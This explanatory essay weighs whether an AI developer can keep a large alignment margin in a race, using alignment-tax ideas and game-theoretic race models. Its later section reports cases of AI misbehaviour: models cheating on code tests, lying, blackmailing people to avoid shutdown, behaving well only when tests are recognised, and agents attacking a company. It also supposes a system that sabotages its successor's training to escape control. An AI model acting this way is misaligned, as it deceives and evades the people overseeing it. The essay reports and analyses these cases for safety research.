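# Can an AI developer keep a large alignment margin in a race?

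## What an alignment margin is and what it can cost a developer

An alignment margin is the allowance for error that an AI developer builds into its systems because nobody knows how well aligned they need to be. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system tries to do what the people responsible for it want, including when those people are not watching. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI developer Anthropic define the term more concretely, calling a system aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Under either definition, a system can be more or less aligned, and how much alignment is enough became a practical question once developers began using their AI systems to help build the next ones.

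The alignment threshold is the degree of alignment above which a system can safely do that work, including the work of aligning its successors. Its value is unknown, but a developer can estimate it and choose how far above the estimate to aim. That distance is the developer's margin. A developer with a thin margin aims just above its estimate, while one with a large margin aims well above any value that seems plausible.

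A developer with no competitors could take its time. Frontier companies are those with the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not the systems have been released. These companies have competitors, and they measure their lead over the closest rival in months. Some may be racing, which means developing as fast as possible whatever the state of safety work. The alternative is pacing, which means going more slowly than the technology allows so that safety work can keep up. In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the AI industry should do this. But a larger alignment margin usually takes time, money or capability, which a developer has to find while its rivals carry on.

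### Why an unknown threshold is a reason to aim high

The idea of a threshold comes from an argument about feedback. Engineers improve a system by testing it, diagnosing its faults and fixing them. A sufficiently aligned system helps at each step by reporting its own faults, and when it works on a successor, it tries to make that successor fit its overseers' wishes better than it does itself, so errors shrink with each generation. A less aligned system has reasons to hide its faults, or passes on its own distorted aims, so errors persist or grow. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who introduced this picture, described a "basin of attraction" around corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* quotes him as writing that a corrigible agent "prefers to build other agents that share the overseer's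 preferences". The threshold is the edge of that basin. Overshooting it wastes some months, but a developer that undershoots it has put a faulty system to work on the tests and code that should reveal the fault, and may not find out until much later, if at all.

The essay that quotes Christiano does not accept the basin picture, as its title makes plain. If the basin's critics are right, developers may be unable to reach a level of alignment at which errors start to correct themselves, and talk of a margin above that level makes a developer's position sound better than it is. Measuring alignment on a single scale is also a simplification. A system might admit its mistakes very reliably and still flatter its users, and it is not obvious how to combine the two into one score.

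### The margin as a probability

A system is aligned enough if its level of alignment, *m*, is at least the true threshold, *T*. Nobody knows *T*, so we treat it as a random quantity. The chance that the system is aligned enough is then F(*m*) = P(*T* ≤ *m*). If the developer's best estimate of *T* is a median, it is as likely to be too low as too high, so a system built exactly to that estimate has a 50% chance of being aligned enough. The margin is the extra alignment that raises this chance above 50%.

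The numbers in this table are invented. Each step up in alignment costs the same two months.

| Steps above the best estimate | Total delay | F(*m*) | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | – |
| 1 | 2 months | 70% | 20 points |
| 2 | 4 months | 82% | 12 points |
| 3 | 6 months | 89% | 7 points |
| 4 | 8 months | 93% | 4 points |
| 5 | 10 months | 95% | 2 points |

The first two months add ten times as much safety as the last two. Returns diminish like this whenever a developer thinks that thresholds far above its estimate are less likely than thresholds near it. How quickly they diminish is a matter of judgement. Someone who suspects that alignment is very hard will assign a lot of probability to thresholds far above the estimate, so F will rise slowly and the fifth step may add nearly as much safety as the first.

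The table also applies only if the developer knows *m*, and tests of alignment can mislead. Askell and colleagues wrote about two hundred test comparisons for their models and found it "a bit ironic" that the models did best on honesty, since the same models fabricated information in conversation. A developer with tests of that quality has to add measurement error to its uncertainty about *T*, so any given margin protects it less than it seems to. If each new system faced its own independent threshold, a 95% chance of success each time would also fall to about 77% over five generations, though it would stay at 95% if one threshold applied to all of them.

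Competition brings in another probability. Let p(*m*) be the chance that the careful developer is still at the frontier after paying for level *m*, and suppose that otherwise a rival with alignment level *r* takes its place. The chance that the leading system is aligned enough is

p(*m*) × F(*m*) + (1 − p(*m*)) × F(*r*).

Suppose the rival aims exactly at the estimate, so that F(*r*) is 50%. If a four-month delay leaves the careful developer an 80% chance of staying at the frontier, the total is about 76%. If an eight-month delay leaves it only a 40% chance, the total drops to about 67%, even though the developer's own system is safer. If the chance of staying at the frontier after eight months were 90%, the total would be about 89%, and the larger margin would be the better choice. The shape of p therefore matters as much as the shape of F. The formula counts only the leader's system, so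 it can overstate the total for the careful developer. If any frontier system below the threshold can cause a catastrophe, the rival's thin margin is dangerous even while the rival is behind.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the cost of alignment the "alignment tax". *Alignment Tax*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much writing on AI safety appears, defines it as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. This includes money, developer time, computing power ("compute") and lost performance. If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the maximum, alignment would destroy everything useful about the system, leaving a choice between an unaligned AI and none. According to the entry, the real tax probably falls somewhere between these extremes.

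According to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, and Christiano popularised the term. The reading list in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry, *alignment tax*, dates Yudkowsky's article "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time" to February 2017 and Christiano's talk "Current work in AI alignment" to April 2020. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. A few days before the talk, Kokotajlo (2020) addressed the same worry in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, asking how an aligned system could avoid losing out to unaligned ones in performance, cost or date of arrival.

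LessWrong credits Christiano with separating paying the alignment tax from reducing it. To pay it, companies and governments must be willing to accept the tax and not deploy a system until it is aligned. Reducing it takes research, either to advance the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or to make existing algorithms easier to align, until the tax is small enough that developers choose the aligned version. In the table above, a developer that pays the tax moves down a row. Research that reduces the tax shortens the delay in every row, so a developer can have a larger margin for the same lead. The distinction matters in a race because a developer can publish a method that reduces the tax for its rivals too, but it cannot make them willing to wait.

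Askell and colleagues measured the tax by testing language models of different sizes with and without a prompt of fourteen invented conversations, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of programming problems, the prompt made small models worse and the largest ones better. On a word-prediction test, it made models of every size slightly worse. They added that heavier interventions might still carry a tax. The following year, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, warned that a technique with a high tax may never be adopted. It described as good news the low tax of its own method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its further training.

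Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses when its developer aligns it. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning it, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. Leike proposed measuring lost performance by the extra compute an aligned model needs in use to match the unaligned one. If the model has to produce two answers to every question so that the user gets the better one, the tax is 100%.

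Which of the three taxes matters most depends on what the system is for. A product can bear very little performance tax because customers can switch to a competitor, but an AI that does alignment research inside a company has no customers to lose. In Leike's example, having AI do the alignment work for a new model would cost 1% of that model's development budget before tax, and even a 1,000% tax on the work would raise this to only 11%. He adds that the new model must not itself carry a much higher tax than the old one, or the taxes will compound from generation to generation. Delay is harder to tolerate, because alignment research is of little use if it arrives after the capabilities it was meant for. For a developer whose main worry is the system that builds the next system, this suggests that delay deserves more attention than lower benchmark scores.

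*The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that aligning a system can leave its developer better off. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to unaligned models of similar size, which are hard to use because they are not optimized to help. These results concern alignment that customers notice, so they don't show that a margin is free. A margin is alignment beyond what the developer estimates is needed, and a customer who asks for help with a spreadsheet can't tell whether it is there. A developer can therefore gain from the first part of its alignment work and still find the last part expensive.

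### The forms a margin takes

A developer cannot buy "more alignment" directly. It buys activities that it expects to raise *m*, or to reveal that *m* is too low.

| What the developer does | What it mainly costs |
|---|---|
| Tests a finished model for longer before using or selling it | Time, and the revenue from earlier sales |
| Postpones a training run until its safety work has caught up | Time |
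| Moves compute and staff from capability work to safety work | Capability |
| Forgoes training methods that make a model stronger but harder to check | Capability |
| Holds a finished model back from customers, or restricts its use | Revenue |
| Waits before letting a new model help with research on later ones | Time, and more of it as AI does more of the research |

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 includes examples of several of these. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. The latest instance, which Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, is a delay to the next model's pretraining. In the passage of his essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining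 Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November to January, and gives two purposes: better alignment and better protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. Only the time spent on alignment is an alignment margin in the strict sense, and Amodei does not say how the six weeks are divided between the two.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capability teams to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It set itself a 14-day waiting period during which it may not use a new model to make later models more capable, though work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. How much this slows a developer depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one, which stays in use. A developer that finished four such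 models a year would spend 56 days without its best tool for capability research, but it would lose far less than 56 days of progress unless the new model were doing most of that research.

The loss is easier to see when a developer holds a model back. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, recounts that the company held its Mythos model from release between February and June, and that Amodei later said it had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The post's complaint that Anthropic is the only source for the dates of its training delay is fair. The post also quotes Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue. Restrictions on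 use can also reduce sales. Leike recalls that OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had, and that those two found more users, though he notes that the products also differed in other ways.

Calendar delay is how long a developer postpones an activity, and effective delay is how much later a given capability arrives as a result. Only effective delay affects a developer's place at the frontier. If a training run waits six weeks while researchers keep improving their methods, the run starts late but goes better, so the effective delay may be shorter than six weeks. It may also be longer, if the postponed model would have sped up later research.

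### Four views

People who accept most of the above still hold four different positions on whether a careful developer can keep a large margin in a race.

1. Rivals with thinner margins force margins down, because a developer that pays a higher tax loses customers and ground to those that do not.
2. A careful developer can keep a large margin and stay at the frontier, because its example, and its pull on recruits and customers, leads rivals to adopt the same practices; Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".
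3. A large margin lasts only when rivals share it, which takes a common rule, a limit or standard that binds every competing developer at once.
4. No margin that a racing developer can afford is large enough; Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, holds that very small risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China.

One person can hold more than one of these views. Amodei defends the race to the top and asks for legislation in the same essay. Leike says that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear significant alignment taxes without enforced universal standards, which supports both the pessimism about rivals and the case for a common rule.

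Much of the disagreement is about quantities that someone could in principle measure, such as how much time and capability a developer must give up for each further step of alignment, and how many months of lead a careful developer can use. The race to the top depends on whether *r* rises when *m* does or the rival takes advantage of the developer's restraint. Lifland's position depends on F, on whether a few extra months change the odds much. If developers cannot sustain a margin individually, the remaining questions are whether voluntary commitments or law could maintain it, and what margin a law should require when the threshold is unknown.

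## The view that rivals with thinner margins force margins down

A developer that devotes less to safety has more time, compute and staff left for capability, so it should reach any given level of capability sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) states outright that developing AGI without regard for safety is "faster and easier" than developing safe AGI. If so, competition will leave only developers with thin margins at the frontier, because a careful developer must either cut its margin to match its rivals' or fall behind and lose customers, recruits and influence over how governments and the rest of the industry handle AI.

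Rivalry can force margins down even if no developer is reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out this argument as a prisoner's dilemma before disputing it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. A developer that races takes the lead if its rival goes slowly, and avoids losing it if its rival races. So both race and run a risk that neither wanted. An agreement could free them from the dilemma, but Leopold Aschenbrenner called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*.

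Some leaders of frontier companies describe their position in similar terms. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall a question that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, faced at the World Economic Forum in January: would he call for a pause if his competitors were all certain to join it? "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. This predicament is milder than a prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would race even if its rivals had stopped, but it leads to the same behaviour as long as each company expects the others to keep racing.

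### Why a careless winner is worse

A developer that accepts this view and still fears a catastrophe has a reason to reduce its margin deliberately. If it drops out of the race, a less careful developer will build the most capable system. A moderate margin at the frontier may therefore do more good than a large one at a company that no longer matters. On this reasoning, a careful developer should keep the largest margin that still leaves it in front.

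In *hunterjay's shortform*, LessWrong user hunterjay says he thinks that having Anthropic reach recursive self-improvement, the stage at which AI systems improve their own successors, before its best competitor is worth about two years of delay. He expects equally safe results if Anthropic's Claude gets there in 2027 or Google's Gemini does in 2029. He admits that he made the number up, but if it were right, Anthropic should give up first place for safety only if doing so delayed the whole race by more than two years.

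The strength of the argument depends on the gap between F(*m*) and F(*r*), the chances that the developer's system and its rival's are aligned enough. In the earlier example, where the rival's chance was 50%, a four-month margin was better than an eight-month one. If the rival's chance is instead 82% and the odds of staying at the frontier are unchanged, the four-month margin gives an overall chance of 82% and the eight-month margin about 86%. The developer should then choose the larger margin, even though it will probably lose the race.

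The case for cutting a margin therefore depends on how accurately the developer judges its rivals, and it is easy to underestimate how careful a rival is. If two careful developers each believe that the other is careless, both will cut their margins, and each will take the other's cuts as proof that it was right. Governments can reason in the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

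### A race that skill minus safety decides

The standard model of this kind of race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

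A team receives 1 if its own system works safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's system works safely, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and the leader's skill exceeds its rival's by Δ. We can derive the leader's safety in four steps.

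1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ.
2. If the rival wins by a hair, its system is safe with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is its payoff.
3. If the rival lets the leader win, the leader's system is safe with probability *s*, and the rival's payoff is *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The rival therefore undercuts the leader only if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

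The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 when *e* = 1 and 0.4 when *e* = 0.5. To check the second case, suppose the leader tried for 0.5. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which is better for it than the 0.25 it would get by standing aside. If the leader chooses 0.4, undercutting would give the rival just under 0.2 and standing aside gives it 0.2, so it stands aside.

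With a lead of 0.2, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.2 whatever the rival's attitude, because a rival that took no precautions would only draw level. The leader can go above that only because the rival would rather live with the leader's system than gamble on its own. If both teams choose at the same moment and the leader wins ties, any level between Δ and Δ/*e* can be stable, so the formula gives the leader's best case. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, for example, a rival that has already cut its safety to 0.1 holds the leader to 0.3. In each of these outcomes the leader's safety equals its rival's plus its lead, which is a precise version of "the margin it can afford".

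In the model, each unit of safety lowers a developer's score by one unit. If it lowered the score by *t* units instead, the same derivation would give the leader a safety level of Δ/(*te*), so halving *t*, the alignment tax, would double the leader's safety until it reached 1. The view that rivals force margins down is therefore most persuasive where the tax is high, the lead is short and the rival badly wants to win.

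### What the model implies for a margin

Armstrong and colleagues' model is compatible with an alignment threshold, though they do not mention one. If the unknown threshold *T* is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that a system with safety level *s* is above it is exactly *s*. A developer facing such a threshold would therefore calculate that its system is "safe with probability *s*", so the model already accounts for the value of margins under an unknown threshold. The best estimate of *T* is then 0.5, and the leader's safety level exceeds it only if its lead is greater than *e*/2. In both versions of the example, the leader's safety level is below this estimate, at 0.2 and 0.4.

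If the threshold is evenly spread, every unit of safety is equally valuable. If thresholds far above the estimate are less likely, each extra unit of safety adds less, and the leader's position changes. The rival then undercuts whenever the safety level it needs to win gives it a better chance than (1 − *e*) × F(*m*). An example can use the invented numbers from the earlier table, with the leader four months ahead and *e* set at 0.2.

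If the leader takes a six-month margin, its system has an 89% chance of being aligned enough. The rival could win with a margin of just under two months, which is worth about 70% to it, but standing aside is worth 0.8 × 89%, or about 71%, so it stands aside. If the leader takes eight months, its chance rises to 93%. The rival could now win with just under four months, worth about 82%, while standing aside is worth only about 74%, so the rival undercuts the leader. The last months of a large margin are the hardest to defend because they add so little safety that a rival loses almost nothing by skipping them.

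### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask how the danger changes with the number of teams and with what the teams know. They let each team's skill fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. A high μ means that skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every team's |
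|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In the first column, nobody knows anyone's skill, so each of *n* teams chooses the same safety level *s* and wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it expects to gain *se*ε/μ. The cut also makes its own system more dangerous, but this matters only if it wins, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). With more teams, each is less likely to win and so has less to lose from cutting safety, and every team cuts more. When all skills are public, extra teams do harm by shrinking the leader's average lead over the second team, which is μ/(*n* + 1).

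In one case, adding teams lowers the model's risk of disaster instead of raising it. If each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, only weak teams cut their safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the formulas give a 4.7% chance of disaster with two teams and 4.0% with five.

In every row of the table, the risk is higher when teams know more. A leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut its precautions, whereas a team that knows nothing sets its precautions for an average opponent. Developers publish benchmark scores for their released models and constantly compare themselves with one another, so they are probably closer to the right-hand column than the left, although each can still hide its internal systems.

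The teams also harm themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model and gives each team's expected payoff. With two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 and public skills, each team's expected payoff is 1/6. If both had committed to total safety, the more skilled team would still have won, and each team's expected payoff would have been 1/2. Both would gladly sign an agreement to do this, but without one, neither can risk acting as if it existed.

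### Competitive pressure as a slope

Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, defines competitive pressure as how much a developer's chance of winning rises with each extra unit it invests in winning, with the rival's investment held fixed. The pressure is zero if effort has no effect on the result, as in a lottery. It is close to zero when one side is so far ahead that a little more effort changes almost nothing. It is high when the two sides are level, because a small investment can then decide the race.

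*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) uses a standard contest formula that produces such a curve. A player of strength *x* facing a rival of strength *y* wins with probability *x*^α / (*x*^α + *y*^α), where α measures how decisive an advantage is. If α is 4 and strength is proportional to investment, a player level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 59% by investing 10% more. The same increase adds less than two percentage points for a player twice as strong as its rival, and about two and a half for a player half as strong.

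According to Dafoe, rising pressure drives some competitors out, and those who stay put more into winning and less into everything else they value, including safety. This can happen even when the risk falls only on the person taking it, as when a competitor ruins their own health to keep up, and it gets worse when the risk falls on others. This view therefore implies that margins shrink as rivals draw level, and that a developer with a long lead can keep a large margin for as long as the lead lasts. This pattern is a less reliable guide to laggards. It predicts that they ease off when they are far behind, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who had fallen behind in a laboratory race showed a stronger tendency to choose the unsafe option.

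### If any careless developer can cause the catastrophe

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's safety matters, whereas in Polborn's, the least careful player sets the risk for everyone. Each player in Polborn's model chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make it stronger in the contest. If any player's restrictions reach a critical level of looseness, which nobody knows in advance, all the players suffer the catastrophe.

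A player more careful than its loosest rival then lowers its chance of winning without reducing the risk. It does better by loosening its restrictions to match that rival, so in a pure-strategy equilibrium (where nobody randomises) everyone chooses the same level of restriction. The player that values winning most has the strongest reason to loosen further, so which levels can last depends only on that player. If a technical advantage is decisive enough, the only equilibrium has minimal restrictions, even when every player cares far more about avoiding the catastrophe than about winning.

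This is the harshest version of the view, because a margin that rivals do not share provides no safety. It also undermines the argument about careless winners. When any frontier system can cause the catastrophe, a careless rival's system remains a danger even if a careful developer comes first with a thinner margin. To make the world safe, the careful developer would have to use its position to restrain the rival, through government or some technical advantage, and the argument is incomplete without an account of how it would do so.

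In Polborn's model, a stricter common level can also be stable unless an advantage is too decisive, because a player that broke away from it would raise the risk to itself. If the players move one after another and can see each other's choices, only the best of the stable levels remains. Thin margins are then a failure to coordinate, which companies could in principle overcome without anyone forcing them to.

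### The Chicago study of a crowded market

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide a limited stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of "doom" but delays AGI's arrival. The paper then examines what happens when the same total resources are split among more firms.

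Splitting the industry among more firms moves resources from safety to speed, so the industry as a whole goes faster and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical number of firms, the race continues even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an account from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026): "Because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would still suffer any catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

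*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Suppose that a firm would lose *L* in a catastrophe, and that the probability of one is *q* if the firm stays out of the race and *q* + δ if it joins. Joining then adds δ*L* to the firm's expected loss. If the firm thinks that its participation makes no difference to the probability, it takes δ to be zero, and the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision, however large *L* is. That may be a fair description of a small company entering a crowded race, but it is much less convincing for a company at the frontier, whose δ is well above zero because its own system could cause the catastrophe.

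Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer when there are few firms and more dangerous when there are many. The effect on safety reverses at the same critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources let a developer spend more on safety alongside its capability work, so a government that capped compute would slow the race but make its outcome more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can invest in both safety and capabilities. Nobody knows which side of the critical number today's industry is on, so the result is better taken as a reason for caution about compute caps than for rejecting them.

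The model also explains why an executive might ask for regulation while investing billions in the race. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that such calls need not be public-spirited, because a constraint on every firm relieves each of the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace. A firm that wanted to keep a margin could benefit from a rule requiring one. Because the firm may be acting in its own interest, outsiders have reason to look closely at which rule it proposes. Limiting the number of competitors would also benefit the companies already in the market.

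Economists disagree about the effect of additional rivals. In Polborn's earlier model, players are most reckless when there are exactly two, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field. His equilibrium condition implies that this holds only if the player keenest to win values winning less than it fears the catastrophe. If that player values winning more, a third rival makes recklessness worse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that each lab generally races harder when there are more labs. When each lab's system carries a fixed hazard of its own, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. On balance, these results favour having fewer developers, though the models are too simple to show how many would be too few.

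One result in the Chicago study counts against the view. If a firm can credibly commit to slower, safer development, its competitors should slow down too, because they have less to fear from it. In the simple two-team race, by contrast, a leader that raises its safety above Δ/*e* only gives its rival a chance to overtake. The two cases differ in whether a rival responds to restraint by slowing down or by trying to overtake, and the view assumes that it will try to overtake.

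### Rivals who respond and customers who value safety

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, describe the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues as static games, in which each firm decides only once. Real developers can revise their margins with each new AI system. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach their equilibrium gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts. But a developer that can see its rivals' cuts can also see their restraint, and can make its own restraint depend on theirs. Mutual restraint can then hold without an agreement. Hidden capabilities make this restraint harder to sustain, which reverses the 2013 finding that ignorance of capabilities is safest. A developer's willingness to pay for safety may also change during the race, for example if its leaders come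 to believe that their next system is dangerous.

The score *c* − *s* also leaves out customers. Safety only lowers it, and no buyer prefers the safer product. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can all change the outcome. Parents pay extra for safe baby products, and carmakers advertise their safety records. But such demand is not guaranteed. When Ford sold seat belts as a $27 option, about 2% of buyers took them.

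Dafoe answers by defining safety as the part that competition neglects, which excludes precautions that also help a developer win. Only part of an alignment margin counts as safety in this sense. A business may pay for a system that does not delete its files or leak its data, but it has little reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

If customers in the two-team race repay both teams a share *k* of what safety costs them, the cost of each unit of safety falls from 1 to 1 − *k*, and the leader's safety rises to Δ/((1 − *k*)*e*). With a lead Δ of 0.2 and *e* = 1, repaying half the cost would raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4, which is still below the best estimate of the threshold. If customers repaid more than the whole cost, the race would favor safety, because the safer team would also have the higher score.

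## The view that a careful developer can keep a large margin and stay at the frontier

A developer may not have to choose between a large alignment margin and a place at the frontier if customers, recruits or rivals reward it for its care. Some kinds of AI safety do sell. People who hold this view argue that well-aligned systems make better products, that good practices spread from a leading company to the others, or that a developer that waits can learn from a rival's mistakes.

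Anthropic is the obvious example. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wants people to stop entrusting Anthropic's Amodei with so much power, yet he notes that the company is "currently winning that AI race" and has made a profit in two consecutive quarters. So a company can lead while having a reputation for safety. But that reputation is little evidence of a large margin, because a company can earn it with a thin margin if its rivals' margins are thinner.

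### Alignment as product quality

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, claims that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, an automated auditor. One AI model holds realistic conversations with the model under test, designed to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other misbehaviour. A second model scores the transcripts. Rinehart reports that misalignment on this measure fell sharply during 2025, even as models became more capable, and that Google and OpenAI, as well as Anthropic, made significant progress.

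He relies heavily on Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to lead alignment work at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls being nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo. Developers were training models much more heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, and the results were worrying. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on the tests for its code, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most models of the period would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, scored far better than the Claude models released in May, and Leike puts OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from around the same time, on a par with it. Leike was struck by how simple the remedies were. Some extra training data and prompts reduced one class of misbehaviour, including the blackmail, to "essentially 0".

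A business has reason to pay for this work, because a coding assistant that cheats on its tests gives the customer broken software. Some writers on AI safety call such work an "alignment windfall", meaning an investment that a company expects to help align very powerful AI and also to improve its finances within about a year. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. Tools that let engineers look inside a model could be another, since they can reveal both hidden aims and ordinary bugs. In the two-team race, safety work is a windfall when it brings in more money from customers than it costs.

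It is less clear whether competition caused the improvement. Three companies improved at about the same time, which could have happened because customers were punishing bad behaviour, because the companies' researchers had learned from one another, or because those researchers were as worried as Leike was. xAI also faced the same market, yet Rinehart calls its record "a different story altogether". He warns that the trend may not continue after the next large jump in capability.

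When developers compete on a score, a model that recognises a test can distort the result by behaving well only while the test lasts. Leike's team looked for test recognition in Opus 4.5, found training data that caused much of it, and removed that data. The model then recognised tests less often and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks the effect on Anthropic's scores is fairly small, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models. A developer that wanted a good score more than an aligned model would have had little reason to look for the problem.

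### Alignment that buyers cannot see

Customers can reward only what they notice. If a company gives an AI system 10,000 tasks a year and the system fakes its results once in 1,000 tasks, the company will encounter about ten faked results and may switch to a competitor. If the system does something disastrous once in 100 million tasks, the company has a 0.01% chance of seeing it that year. The developer has a better chance of finding the fault because it can look at all its customers' tasks, but its sales don't depend on finding it.

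Besides being rare, some faults may appear only in situations that customers never create. A system could produce spreadsheets honestly for years and still sabotage the training of its successor, because only the training work gives it a chance to escape human control. An alignment margin protects mainly against failures of this kind.

Improving a product could still improve alignment indirectly. If the same trait makes a system honest about both spreadsheets and its successor, work that pays for itself also improves the alignment that nobody can see. Leike gives some grounds for this hope. He thinks developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a system that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and whose work they can still read and check. If that is the alignment threshold, commercially useful methods might take a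 developer a good part of the way to it.

But he also describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models produce. Once they can't, he compares the work to improving a score on a test that researchers cannot look at and do not fully trust. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for Anthropic's staff, contains the same two judgements, that most current models are "pretty well aligned" and that the problem in the title remains. Customers would pay for good alignment in current models but have no way of checking progress on the unsolved problem.

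The progress of 2025 did not prevent serious failures in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Amodei named two warning signs when he called for a slower pace: early evidence of AI improving itself, and the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were in one of OpenAI's own evaluations at the time, so customer complaints could not have exposed the fault beforehand.

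### The race to the top

In what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", a company shows by example that a responsible practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then lead others to adopt it. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. Recruits matter most in his account of how good practices spread, and they can see more of how a company works than customers can. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of a particular practice. Amodei asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Published safety methods also spread because rivals can use them, and published analyses of risk help outsiders judge the whole industry.

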